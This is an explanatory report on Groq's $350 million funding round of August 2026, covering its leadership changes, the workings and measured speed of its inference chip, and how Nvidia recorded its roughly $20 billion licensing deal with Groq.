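# Groq's $350 million funding round of August 2026

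## What did Groq announce in August 2026?

Groq is an American company that runs artificial intelligence (AI) models for customers in data centres on four continents. It has no connection with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. On 17 August 2026, Groq announced a $350 million funding round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, led by Disruptive, an investment firm in Dallas. The release from Groq (2026) also listed "planned participation" from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and said the round was still subject to closing conditions.

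Nvidia's involvement is odd because Groq spent most of its history designing a chip to compete with Nvidia's. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed that design and hired Groq's founder, in a deal that press reports valued at about $20 billion. Groq kept its data centres and became a cloud company, and it now plans to fill them with Nvidia equipment.

### Whether Nvidia has invested

Groq used the word "Closes" in the headline of its release, but the last paragraph said the fundraise was "subject to customary closing conditions". In a private share sale, investors first sign an agreement to buy at a certain price. They pay and receive their shares later, at the closing, once both sides have met the agreement's conditions, such as shareholder consents or regulatory approvals. Some rounds close in stages, with the lead investor paying first and others following weeks later. A staged closing would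 reconcile the two statements, but Groq has not said that this round had one.

Press reports from the same day differed on whether Nvidia had already joined the round. Dina (2026), in *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*, wrote that Nvidia "joined in". Deutscher (2026), in *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*, wrote that Nvidia would join later and noted that Groq did not specify the amount. PYMNTS's *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (2026) kept to Groq's own wording. Two days later, Ticong (2026), in *Groq Raises $350M to Expand AI Cloud With NVIDIA Infrastructure*, still described Nvidia as "expected to participate". The most specific account is a Chinese-language Cailian Press item on the financial site Eastmoney, *美国AI推理云独角兽Groq宣布完成3.5亿美元A轮融资 英伟达计划参投* (2026), which reported that Nvidia had signed a statement of intent to invest but had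 not yet closed the investment. Cailian gave no source for that detail.

A few days earlier, in a release about joining Nvidia's partner programme for cloud companies, Groq had referred to "NVIDIA's participation in our recent Series A" as if it had already happened. The Russian site ServerNews covered the partnership on 14 August in *Круг замкнулся* (2026), so this looser wording came before the announcement of the round. The announcement's more careful wording deserves more weight because it dealt with the round itself. Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised Groq, confirmed the size and valuation in its own notice and mentioned Nvidia only as the licensee in the previous year's deal.

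It is unclear whether the round has since closed, and the evidence does not confirm that Nvidia has invested in Groq. Groq's August releases give no amount for Nvidia, whose contribution could be a token sum or a large part of the total. If Nvidia's money counts towards the $350 million, as the wording suggests, Groq had received less than that when it announced the round.

The round is called a "Series A", which usually means the first large round of a young company, but Groq is ten years old. A May 2026 report by Axios probably explains the name. The Star's *Groq targets $650 million fundraise after Nvidia licensing deal, Axios reports* (2026) relayed that shareholders would first collect the rest of their cash from the Nvidia deal and then have the chance to invest in a new company, "Groq 2.0". Groq, Inc. issued the June release and Groq LLC issued the August one, but neither release explains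 how the two entities are related.

### The founders and their successors

Jonathan Ross and Doug Wightman founded Groq in 2016. Ross came from Google, where he had started its in-house AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, as a side project. The World Economic Forum's short profile *Jonathan Ross* credits him with designing and implementing the core elements of the first-generation chip.

Ross left for Nvidia in December 2025 with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Simon Edwards then became chief executive, according to RTTNews' *Groq Enters Into a Non-Exclusive Licensing Agreement With Nvidia for Inference Technology*. Edwards had been at the company for three months. Groq (2025) had announced him as its new finance chief on 22 September.

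Groq's chief executive is now Adam Winter. Dina's article gives the post to Wightman, apparently by mistake. Groq named Winter as chief executive in its June 2026 funding release and quoted him under that title in the partnership release days before Dina's article. Wightman is not among the eight executives listed on Groq's leadership page, *From silicon to cloud*. Winter spent more than a decade at the network equipment maker Cisco and joined Groq in 2024 to run its international business.

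The rest of the new team also fits the new business, and none of them made a career in chip design. Alan Rice, the chief operating officer, worked on data centres at xAI and Meta after a career in US Navy submarine operations. Sinclair Schuller and Rakesh Malhotra, who run technology and product, worked together at the software firm Apprenda and later co-founded another, Nuvalence. Matt Eng, the finance chief, also came from enterprise software.

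### Disruptive on both sides of the price

Alex Davis, the founder and chief executive of Disruptive, is also Groq's executive chairman. His firm was a large backer well before the Nvidia deal. In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup Groq Nears $600 Million Funding Deal* (2025) reported that Disruptive had committed more than $300 million to the round Groq was then raising. Disruptive and Infinitum, another investment firm, led the $650 million round of June 2026. Both hold seats on Groq's board, as The Next Web's *Groq’s $650M raise* (2026) noted, and according to Axios both had agreed to cover any part of the round that other investors did not take up.

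A round's valuation determines how much of the company the new money buys. At $3.5 billion, including the new money, $350 million buys a tenth of Groq. At $7 billion it would buy a twentieth. Existing owners normally want a high valuation and the incoming investor a low one, so outsiders can learn something from the figure they agree on. Outsiders may learn less from the $3.5 billion figure because the same person leads both Groq and the round's lead investor.

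It isn't obvious which way that pushes the price. Suppose an investor owns a fraction *s* of a company before a round and supplies a fraction *q* of the new money. If the round raises *I* at a valuation of *P*, new money included, the investor ends up with

*s* + (*q* − *s*) × *I*/*P*

of the company. When *q* is larger than *s*, a low price leaves the investor with more of the company, at the expense of owners who sit the round out. When *q* is smaller, a high price protects its holding. When the two are equal, the price makes no difference to its share at all. To take invented numbers, an investor with 30% of Groq who supplied 60% of the $350 million would finish with 33% at a $3.5 billion valuation and 31.5% at $7 billion. Groq's announcement gives neither Disruptive's stake nor its portion of the round, so the sign of the effect is unknown. There is a further pull upwards, because investment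 firms report the value of their holdings to their own backers and a higher price makes the old stake look better.

The price may still be fair, since boards often leave such decisions to directors with nothing to gain from them, and any other buyers in the round had to accept the same terms. But Groq did not say it had done this, and it named no investor besides Disruptive and Nvidia. The $3.5 billion is therefore a price that a well-informed insider agreed to, which is weaker evidence of what an outsider would pay. If Nvidia completes its purchase, that would add a buyer from outside the board, though one with commercial ties to Groq.

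### What the money will buy

AI computing consists of training and inference. Training uses data to compute a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, before the model is used. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. PYMNTS gives the examples of a chatbot answering a customer's question and a system analysing a financial document. Training is a large upfront cost, while the cost of inference recurs with every request and grows with the number of users, which is why Groq's investors talk about inference so much. Groq (2026) estimated in its June release that inference will eventually need 15 to 20 times as much computing as training, but cited no source.

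Groq sells inference by the token. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so one trillion tokens is about 750 billion words.

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose chips that carry out many calculations in parallel and are used for both training and inference. Groq's language processing unit (LPU) is for inference only. Its selling point was speed, as *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips* (Goldman, 2024) explained when Ross was still presenting the chip as a faster and cheaper alternative to Nvidia's.

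Groq wrote in its August release that the new money will support customers who want "medium and larger sized clusters" of Nvidia computing "for training and inference". In June the company had spoken of using its funds for inference alone. Deutscher pointed out that the LPUs Nvidia now makes from Groq's design cannot do training, so Groq will presumably run that work on the Nvidia GPUs installed alongside them. Groq, which began as an alternative to the GPU, is now raising money partly to rent GPUs out. Ticong noted that a firm that moves its work to Groq gets a different cloud provider but may depend on Nvidia's hardware as much as before.

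Groq calls its new business a "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out AI computing capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out capacity, but as one business among many. CoreWeave is a well-known neocloud. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity* that CoreWeave's customers have begun to care less about whether chips are available and more about response times and getting extra capacity for short peaks. Groq has always advertised fast responses.

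Neoclouds measure their size in megawatts, the electrical power that their sites can supply to equipment, because power limits how many chips of any make a building can run. Groq said in August that it had 54 megawatts of capacity, about the average consumption of 45,000 American homes, and that it expects to pass 200 megawatts in 2027. This is small for the industry. Nvidia is backing an 8-gigawatt project for OpenAI in Ohio, roughly 150 times Groq's present capacity. Megawatts do not measure how efficient the chips are or how many of them paying customers are using.

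### Groq's own figures

Groq supplied all the figures that describe its business in the announcement: 13 data centres, 54 megawatts, more than six million developers, thousands of "AI-native" companies and trillions of tokens a week. News reports repeated these figures, sometimes incorrectly (Deutscher gives 57 megawatts).

The figure for developers needs the most care. Groq gave it as "more than five million" on 22 June and "more than six million" eight weeks later, while the number of data centres stayed at 13. Groq does not define a developer or disclose how many pay in either release, so the count may include everyone who ever opened an account. In August 2024, Goldman reported, 300,000 developers had access to Groq's cloud, the vast majority used it free of charge, and Ross said that little more than 30 customers had paid access because capacity was short. The proportion who pay has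 probably changed since then, but the number of developers is still a poor guide to revenue.

### Chronology

- 2016: Ross and Wightman found Groq.
- November 2019: Groq has its first chips and early customers, according to Stuart Pann, a new board member, in AIwire (2019).
- February 2024: A video of a model on Groq's chips writing hundreds of words in under a second spreads on X, and thousands of developers ask for access.
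- 5 August 2024: Groq announces a $640 million round at a valuation of $2.8 billion, with BlackRock in the lead.
- September 2025: Groq raises $750 million at $6.9 billion, a figure that The Asia Business Daily's *Valuation Drops from $6.9 Billion to $3.5 Billion* sets against the later price.
- 24 December 2025: Nvidia licenses Groq's technology and hires Ross and Madra; Edwards takes over as chief executive.
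- March 2026: Nvidia launches the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of inference chips that uses the licensed design.
- March 2026: Two US senators write to Nvidia about the deal, Warren and Blumenthal, in *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to Nvidia on Groq Deal*.
- 28 May 2026: News breaks that Groq is asking its existing investors for $650 million.
- 22 June 2026: Groq confirms the $650 million and presents Winter as chief executive and Davis as chairman.
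- 14 August 2026: ServerNews reports that Groq has joined Nvidia's partner programme.
- 17 August 2026: Groq announces the $350 million round.
- 24 August 2026: NVIDIA (2026) declares the Groq 3 LPX in full production and names Nebius, a competing AI cloud, as the first to adopt it.
- 24 August 2026: Groq announces that it will install the same racks with the computer maker Dell and calls itself "among the first adopters".

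## How does Groq's chip generate text so quickly?

Groq's LPUs are fast because they hold the whole model in on-chip memory, which they can read far faster than a GPU reads its own memory. On-chip memory is small, so Groq needs hundreds of chips to hold a model that fits on one GPU.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

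The hardware stores some intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step. Prefill fills the cache with results for the prompt. Decode reads the cache at every step and adds to it, so the cache grows with the length of the conversation.

Prefill determines how long a user waits for the first word, and decode determines how quickly the rest follow. The speeds Groq advertises are decode speeds, which matter more now than they did when Groq designed the chip. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that reasoning models generate a long sequence of "thoughts" before the answer, all during decode.

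### The memory limit on a GPU

In a conventional model, every decode step uses all the parameters, also called weights. A GPU keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and has to bring them across to its arithmetic units again for each token. This gives a simple upper limit for one user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 GB. Nvidia's H100 GPU reads 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so reading all the weights, which it must do for each token, takes 21 milliseconds and limits it to at most 48 tokens a second. Each token also needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all. At its peak rate of roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the H100 could do this arithmetic in 0.07 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99%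 of the time when it serves a single user.

When few users share a chip, using a watt for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than using it for arithmetic, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026). Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova all built chips on that principle, though Cerebras makes one very large chip while Groq links many small ones.

GPU memory has also become faster. Ma and Patterson list Nvidia's current Rubin GPU with eight HBM stacks at about 2 TB/s each. The total of 16.4 TB/s puts the ceiling for the same model at 234 tokens a second. Nvidia specifies 22 TB/s, which raises the ceiling to 314.

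Several GPUs can also share a model, each reading part of it at the same time. Together, eight H100s can generate at most about 380 tokens a second with the 70 GB model, but exchanging results slows them down somewhat. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in February 2024 that eight H100s could give each user about 280 tokens a second on Mixtral, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. GPUs can therefore serve one person quickly, but using them this way is expensive.

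### The same sum for the LPU

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is on the processor chip, next to the arithmetic units. It is much faster than HBM but takes up far more chip area per byte. GPUs have only a little of it, for temporary copies of data. Groq's first-generation chip has SRAM but no HBM.

Groq's product brief (2024) lists 230 MB of SRAM per chip, with a bandwidth of "up to 80 TB/s". An H100 has almost 350 times as much memory. At 230 MB per chip, the 70 GB model needs at least 305 LPUs, before allowing space for the KV cache or the program's instructions.

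If the 305 chips form an assembly line, each holds a slice of the model and passes its result to the next. With a single user, only one chip is busy at a time, so the chips' bandwidths can't be added together. Generating each token requires reading all 70 GB of weights, 230 MB at a time, at 80 TB/s, which takes 0.875 milliseconds. That sets a ceiling of about 1,140 tokens a second, 24 times the H100's. Groq's engineers put the delay on each link between chips at 722 nanoseconds. Over 304 links this adds 0.22 milliseconds and lowers the ceiling to about 910.

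The 230 MB agrees with Groq's technical papers, but the 80 TB/s does not. Abts, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Think Fast*, the first full account of the chip, calculated the SRAM bandwidth from the number of memory banks:

2 halves × 44 slices × 2 banks × 320 bytes = 56,320 bytes per clock cycle

At one billion cycles a second, this is about 56 TB/s. Much of that capacity is used for other purposes, such as storing results and fetching instructions. According to the paper, the matrix units, which use the weights, receive 32 bytes on each of 320 lanes per cycle, or about 10 TB/s. The chip normally runs at 900 MHz, which lowers both figures by a tenth.

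If the chips worked strictly one after another at 10 TB/s, they could generate only about 146 tokens a second, fewer than Groq has demonstrated. They probably work partly in parallel. Workshop slides from Groq (2024) show eight chips sharing each set of layers, with each chip multiplying its own part of the same matrices. Eight chips at 10 TB/s each provide about 80 TB/s in total, so the original ceiling is still about right, though for a different reason.

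| Hardware reading the weights for one user | Bandwidth | Ceiling for a 70 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens/s |
| One Rubin GPU, from Ma and Patterson's table | 16.4 TB/s | 234 tokens/s |
| One Rubin GPU, Nvidia's specification | 22 TB/s | 314 tokens/s |
| LPUs one at a time, product brief | 80 TB/s | 1,140 tokens/s |
| LPUs one at a time, SRAM figure in *Think Fast* | 56 TB/s | 805 tokens/s |
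| LPUs one at a time, flow into the matrix units | 10 TB/s | 146 tokens/s |
| LPUs in groups of eight, flow into the matrix units | 82 TB/s | 1,170 tokens/s |

All these ceilings leave out the KV cache and the link delays. Software techniques such as speculative decoding can also exceed them. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. SemiAnalysis estimated that this would raise its eight-GPU figure from 280 to nearly 420.

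### How the compiler sets the timetable

Fast memory only helps if the data reaches the arithmetic units on time. Most processors manage this timing while the program runs. A GPU's caches hold copies of recently used data, so a read is quick when the data is in the cache and slow when it isn't. Other circuits, called arbiters, decide which of two units can use a shared connection first. This works well on average, but it makes it impossible to predict exactly how long a step will take.

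Groq removed the caches and arbiters and moved their work to the compiler, the software that translates a model into machine instructions. The chip described in *Think Fast* consists of vertical strips, each with one function, such as memory or matrix multiplication. Data moves sideways across the strips one step per clock cycle, and the strips operate on it as it passes. The hardware doesn't track where data came from or where it is going, so each instruction has to run in the same cycle that the right data arrives, or it will compute with the wrong numbers.

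Adding two lists of numbers, for example, takes four instructions. Two memory strips read the lists onto the belt, an arithmetic strip adds them, and a memory strip stores the result. Abts and colleagues give the time for each instruction as

*T* = *N* + *d* + *δ*

where *N* is the number of tiles in the strip, *d* is the instruction's fixed delay and *δ* is the number of cycles the data spends travelling to the next strip. If one list starts five steps further from the adder than the other, the compiler issues its read five cycles earlier. It does this for 144 separate queues of instructions and fills the gaps with instructions to do nothing for a set number of cycles. Because the compiler does the planning, the circuits that control instructions take up less than 3% of the chip.

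Groq built this technology before large language models were a big business. In the 2020 paper's test, the chip ran ResNet-50, an image classifier, at 20,400 images a second, processing them one at a time. The engineers could use that model's timing to project the speed of larger versions without running them.

### How many chips act as one

Extending the timetable to hundreds of chips is harder because each chip has its own clock, and the clocks run at slightly different rates. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes how Groq deals with this.

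Two neighbouring chips first measure the delay on the cable between them by sending a counter value across and back. Over 100,000 trials, the delay on the cables inside one eight-chip unit averaged about 217 cycles and varied very little. One chip then keeps sending its counter to the other as a reference, and the other adds the measured delay and adjusts its own counter to match. The correction spreads from chip to chip until they all share a common time. All the chips then start a program in the same cycle, and they pause briefly during long computations to remove any drift.

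Once the chips' clocks are synchronized, the compiler can schedule data movement between chips as it does within a single chip. It assigns every transfer a cable and a clock cycle, so two transfers never compete for the same link. In an ordinary network, one processor requests data from another and waits for the reply. Groq's chips skip the request because the sending chip's program already specifies the cycle in which to transmit. Skipping it helps most with short messages, where waiting takes longer than sending, and decode for a single user involves mostly short messages.

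Most networks resend a damaged message, but in Groq's system a resend would disrupt every later step in the timetable. Groq's links instead carry extra bits that let the receiving chip repair small errors. If the damage is too great to repair, the system runs the whole inference again.

The 2022 team tested this predictability by running BERT-Large, an older language model, 24,240 times on four chips. Ninety-nine percent of the runs finished within 1,225 microseconds and all of them within 1,300, and the compiler's forecast was usually within 2% of the measured time. This is good evidence for four chips but weaker evidence for a system of several hundred, where each chip has less bandwidth to the rest of the system. According to the paper, that bandwidth is about 50 GB/s per chip in systems of up to 264 chips and about 14 GB/s in larger ones. Because 264 chips hold only 56 GiB (60 GB) of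 data, the 70 GB model needs a larger system and gets the lower bandwidth.

### Measured speed

The Next Platform's *The Battle Begins For AI Inference Compute In The Datacenter* (2024) reports Groq's claim that a full system of 576 LPUs ran Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, at 315 tokens a second. Those chips hold 132 GB between them. The model's weights alone would need 140 GB at two bytes each, so Groq must have stored at least some of them in a smaller format.

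Ross compared this with 10 to 30 tokens a second for a DGX H100, Nvidia's server with eight H100s. Such a server can generate up to about 380 tokens a second for one user, so he was presumably describing one shared by many users. Most companies run them that way, but it makes the gap between the chips look larger than it is. The comparison is also out of date, because one Rubin GPU now has a theoretical maximum speed close to what 576 first-generation LPUs delivered, though Nvidia lists 150 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each chip in the newer Groq 3 LPX.

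*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) reports the most useful independent test. It compares a rack of 72 Groq cards at Argonne National Laboratory with one Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, both running Llama 2 7B, a model a tenth the size. The test timed prefill and decode separately, with prompts and answers of 100 to 1,600 tokens.

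| | GroqRack (72 LPUs) | One A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token, 100-token prompt | 252 ms | 17 ms |
| Wait for first token, 1,600-token prompt | 4,072 ms | 104 ms |
| Decode, one user | 328–336 tokens/s | 73–84 tokens/s |
| Decode, 32 users together | not possible | 553–2,144 tokens/s |

For one user, the Groq rack generated text about four times as fast as the GPU, and its speed hardly changed as the text grew longer. It was up to 39 times slower at prefill, the stage that processes the prompt. Much of that gap comes from software, because the program Groq supplied feeds in the prompt one token at a time instead of in parallel. A better program would narrow the gap, but the GPU would probably still be faster, since prefill depends on parallel arithmetic, which is what GPUs do best.

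The A100 reads 1.6 TB/s and the weights take up 13.5 GB, so memory bandwidth limits it to about 119 tokens a second. It reached roughly two thirds of that. The Groq rack should manage about 760 tokens a second even with its chips working one at a time at the low figure of 10 TB/s. It reached less than half of that, so memory bandwidth was evidently no longer what limited its speed. Usami and colleagues don't break down the rest of the time, but each token had to cross many chips, and an ordinary processor outside the LPUs chose the token and sent it back to the start. Ma and Patterson warn more generally that once a model is spread over many chips, the delay on each small message can matter more than bandwidth.

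### Many users and long contexts

A GPU makes up for its slow memory by batching, or working on several users' requests together. It reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. With eight users, the H100's 21-millisecond pass yields eight tokens, so the total rises to about 380 tokens a second while each user still gets up to 48. Arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 users, but the users' KV caches fill the memory long before that.

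In the Argonne test, the A100 produced more tokens in total than the 72 LPUs when there were more than four users. With 32 users and short texts, it produced over six times as many. With long texts, it produced only 1.7 times as many, because the KV caches outgrew the GPU's memory and some requests had to queue.

The Groq rack could serve only one user at a time. Its 15.4 GiB of SRAM had to hold 12.6 GiB of weights and up to 2 GiB of KV cache for a single conversation, which left too little room for another 2 GiB. The timetable also limits batching, because each program is compiled for a fixed number of requests. A program compiled for eight can't run with five, so Groq would need a separate program for each batch size.

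Larger installations can serve many people at once by keeping the assembly line full, with each group of chips working on a different user's token. But they too run short of memory. The 576 chips that ran Llama 2 70B would have about 62 GB left after storing 70 GB of weights. The model's KV cache takes roughly 0.33 MB per token at two bytes per value, so there is room for about 190,000 tokens. With 72 users, one for each group of eight chips, each user would get about 2,600 tokens, or 2,000 words, for the prompt and answer combined. Many current uses, such as working on a large codebase, need far more.

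Many newer models make the shortage worse because they are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialised parts but use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This helps a GPU system, which reads only the parts it needs, but an LPU system without other memory still has to hold all the parameters in SRAM. At one byte per parameter, that would take more than 2,900 first-generation chips.

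Ma and Patterson conclude that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient" and report that both Groq and Cerebras later had to add external memory. They work at Google, which makes a competing chip, but the calculations above support their conclusion.

### Is the LPU ten times more efficient?

*The Groq® LPU™ Inference Engine 10x More Energy Efficient Than GPUs* (Raghavan, Arsovski and Maheshwari, 2024) claims that Groq's system uses less than a tenth of the energy of a GPU, all else being equal. A longer paper from Groq (2024) attributes this to the LPU moving less data, since moving data uses most of the energy in AI hardware. That reasoning is sound, because fetching a byte from outside the chip takes more energy than reading it from SRAM. But the first paper's claim is about the finished system, while Groq's *What is a Language Processing Unit?* claims only "up to 10x", and only "on an architectural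 level".

Published figures show the LPU and the H100 using roughly the same energy per token, not a tenfold gap. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, puts the LPU at about 1 to 3 joules per token for a 70-billion-parameter model. For models of similar size on an H100, *Position* (2026) collects measurements of about 3.5 joules with eight users, and 1.2 joules when the weights are compressed to four bits each. The comparison is loose because, according to SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*, some figures cover only the chips while others include cooling and power delivery.

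The tenfold claim seems to fit a GPU that serves one person at a time, and hardly anyone who cares about energy runs a GPU that way. HackerNoon's *Groq's Deterministic Architecture Is Rewriting the Physics of AI Inference* attributes to Groq a figure of 10 to 30 joules per token for GPUs. An H100 that draws its full 700 watts to write 48 tokens a second for one user would use about 15 joules per token, which is within that range.

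The LPU also needs to serve many users at once to be energy efficient. Groq's product brief lists an average power of 185 watts per chip, so 576 chips draw about 107 kilowatts. If they generated 315 tokens a second for a single user, each token would use around 340 joules. With 72 simultaneous users at that speed, the energy per token would fall to 4.7 joules. Reaching 3 joules would take about 113 users, but their conversations would share the same SRAM, leaving each user with fewer than 1,700 tokens of context.

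Usami and colleagues didn't measure energy, but a rough estimate from their speeds also suggests that Groq's chips use more energy per token. At an average of 185 watts per chip, their rack would have used about 40 joules per token for the small model, compared with about 5 for an A100 at its full 400 watts. The estimate probably overstates Groq's energy use, since idle chips draw less than the average and a production system would not leave most of its chips idle.

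### Is it cheaper?

Each chip is cheap to make. The Next Platform noted that Groq used an old 14-nanometre manufacturing process and avoided both HBM and the advanced packaging that joins HBM to a processor. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. But a Groq customer needs hundreds of chips, plus the servers, cables and floor space for them.

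SemiAnalysis found in 2024 that Groq's silicon cost less per token than Nvidia's when the Nvidia system was set up for speed. Groq used 576 chips to serve Mixtral, a model that one or two H100s could serve more slowly. Few people were buying such fast service at the time, and GPU clouds didn't offer it because they saw no market for tokens at ten times the usual price.

A more recent cost comparison is too weak to settle the matter. Zafar's *Groq's Inference Chips Are Beating NVIDIA's Blackwell by 5x on Cost* reports figures from one expert at Nebius, a rival AI cloud. The headline says Nvidia's chips cost five times as much per token, but the article's table lists $0.25 per million tokens for Nvidia and $0.10 for Groq, which is 2.5 times as much. Usami and colleagues did not include costs in their study.

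The LPU's price advantage is plausible for customers who want very fast answers from a moderately sized model. For bulk work that isn't urgent, a GPU with a large batch is likely to be cheaper. Whether Groq's cloud can make a profit depends partly on how much of its business comes from customers who want speed.

### Giving each phase its own chip

Since GPUs are better at prefill and LPUs at decode for a single user, a data centre could use both. The GPU would process the prompt and send the KV cache to the LPUs, which would generate the answer. Usami and colleagues calculated from their measurements when this would be worthwhile. Over a modest 25-gigabit network, sending the cache takes 0.21 milliseconds per prompt token, while the LPUs save at least 9 milliseconds per answer token. After a 1,000-token prompt, the combination would be faster than the A100 alone for any answer longer than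 about 24 tokens.

This was a calculation for one small model. The researchers also noted that there is no standard way to move a KV cache between a GPU and another kind of chip. A company that controlled both designs could develop a way to do this, and Nvidia now sells the Groq 3 LPX to work alongside its Rubin GPUs.

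## What did Nvidia get in the $20 billion deal?

Nvidia got the right to use Groq's chip design and hired some of the people who created it. It did not get Groq's cloud business, customers or shares. Nvidia recorded a cost of about $17 billion in its accounts, less than the $20 billion in press reports, and attributed most of it to the staff and their future work.

### The agreement of 24 December 2025

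Groq announced on Christmas Eve that it would give Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its "inference technology". Ross, Madra and "other members of the Groq team" would join Nvidia to develop the technology further. Groq would stay independent and keep running GroqCloud, the service through which customers use its chips.

Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still use the technology and could in principle sell the same rights to one of Nvidia's competitors. A second buyer would probably pay much less, because it would get the design without the people who left. Those people matter a great deal for this chip, because few engineers outside Groq had any reason to learn to write a compiler like Groq's.

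This kind of deal is called a reverse acqui-hire, in which a large company hires a small company's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. In an ordinary acqui-hire, the large company buys the small one, mainly for its staff. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* compares the Groq deal with two earlier ones. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the AI start-up Inflection about $650 million to use its models and hire most of its staff. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, but Meta also received 49% of the shares.

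Nvidia paid more than Meta and received no shares, so the December deal gives it no part of any profit from Groq's cloud. If Nvidia makes its planned investment in the August 2026 round, it will pay separately for a stake.

Neither Groq's announcement nor Nvidia's annual report gives how many staff moved. Groq named two people, and Nvidia wrote only that it had "hired certain Groq employees". They also left out several terms that affect the licence's value, including how long it lasts and whether it covers improvements Groq makes later.

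### How Nvidia recorded the deal

Nvidia's 2026 financial year ended on 25 January 2026, a month after the agreement. Nvidia (2026) described the deal in one paragraph of its annual report to US regulators (Note 2, page 61). It said it had bought no customer contracts, existing products or equity interests. It had paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion, including interest, within a year.

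Nvidia recorded goodwill from the deal, which companies do only when they acquire a business, although Note 2 doesn't call the deal a "business combination". Under Nvidia's accounting policy, a purchase counts as an asset rather than a business if one identifiable item, such as a patent, makes up nearly all the value. The Groq technology made up only about 15%. A buyer can acquire a business in the accounting sense without buying any shares if it gets a working team along with the technology the team uses.

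It then worked out the price. When a buyer pays part of a price later, accountants treat a little of that payment as interest, even if the contract doesn't mention any. This imputed interest doesn't count towards the price. Nvidia's debt for the deal stood at $3.92 billion in January, which brings the total to $16.9 billion.

Nvidia then valued each asset it could identify separately. It listed only one, "developed technology", at $2.5 billion, based on the cost of recreating it. Such an estimate typically covers engineers' pay, test chips and other development costs, often with an allowance for profit.

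Goodwill is whatever remains of the price:

$16.9 billion − $2.5 billion = $14.4 billion

Goodwill therefore makes up 85% of the recorded value. Nvidia attributed it primarily to the workforce and to "future development of the licensed technology".

| How Nvidia paid | $ billion | What Nvidia recorded | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | 13.0 | Developed technology | 2.5 |
| Debt on 25 January 2026 | 3.9 | Goodwill | 14.4 |
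| Total | 16.9 | Total | 16.9 |

The technology and the goodwill account for the whole price, so Nvidia evidently didn't buy any of Groq's data centres or equipment either.

### Later effects on profit and tax

Nvidia will expense the $2.5 billion over five years, at about $500 million a year. Five years is Nvidia's estimate of how long the technology will stay useful, and the licence itself may last longer. Goodwill has no yearly expense, but Nvidia checks once a year whether the goodwill has lost value and records a loss if it has.

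That check is unlikely to show whether the Groq deal worked. Nvidia assigned the goodwill to its Compute & Networking unit and tests the unit as a whole. The unit includes the data-centre business, which had $194 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026. Nvidia could abandon Groq's design and still have no reason to write down the goodwill, as long as its GPUs kept selling.

The split between technology and goodwill also makes little difference to Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia had recorded the entire $16.9 billion as technology with a five-year life, the expense would have been about $3.4 billion a year, compared with operating income of $130 billion in fiscal 2026.

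Nvidia can deduct the $14.4 billion of goodwill from its taxable income. US companies normally spread this deduction over 15 years, so Nvidia would deduct $960 million a year. At the 21% federal tax rate, that would save it about $200 million a year, or $3 billion in total. A company that buys another's shares usually can't deduct the goodwill without a special tax election, so structuring the deal as a licence may have saved Nvidia money compared with buying Groq outright.

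### Licence or acquisition?

Nvidia accounted for the deal partly as a licence and partly as an acquisition. Its cash-flow statement lists the $13.0 billion under "Groq, Inc.", separate from the $1.5 billion it spent on acquisitions that year. But Nvidia seems to have recorded the technology with assets from acquisitions. That category grew by $2.76 billion during the year, while the category for patents and licensed technology grew by only $79 million, too little to include a $2.5 billion licence.

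Economically, the deal was therefore close to buying a chip-design business. This doesn't settle whether Nvidia should have submitted it for merger review, because competition law has its own definitions.

The figures depend on Nvidia's judgement, but there is no particular reason to distrust them. The accounting firm PwC, which audited the annual report, identified only the value of Nvidia's inventory as especially difficult to judge. Accounting rules give Nvidia up to a year after the deal to revise the split between technology and goodwill. Its balance sheet for July 2026 shows no sign of a large revision.

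In November 2026, US securities regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry was at an early stage, and The Wall Street Journal could not determine exactly what it covered. The inquiry isn't evidence of a problem with the Groq figures.

### What the goodwill says about the licence

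The $2.5 billion given for the licence in the accounts is an estimate of cost, so it doesn't follow that the licence is worth that amount or that Nvidia paid $14.4 billion too much. A design can be worth far more than it cost to develop, or nothing if nobody wants the product.

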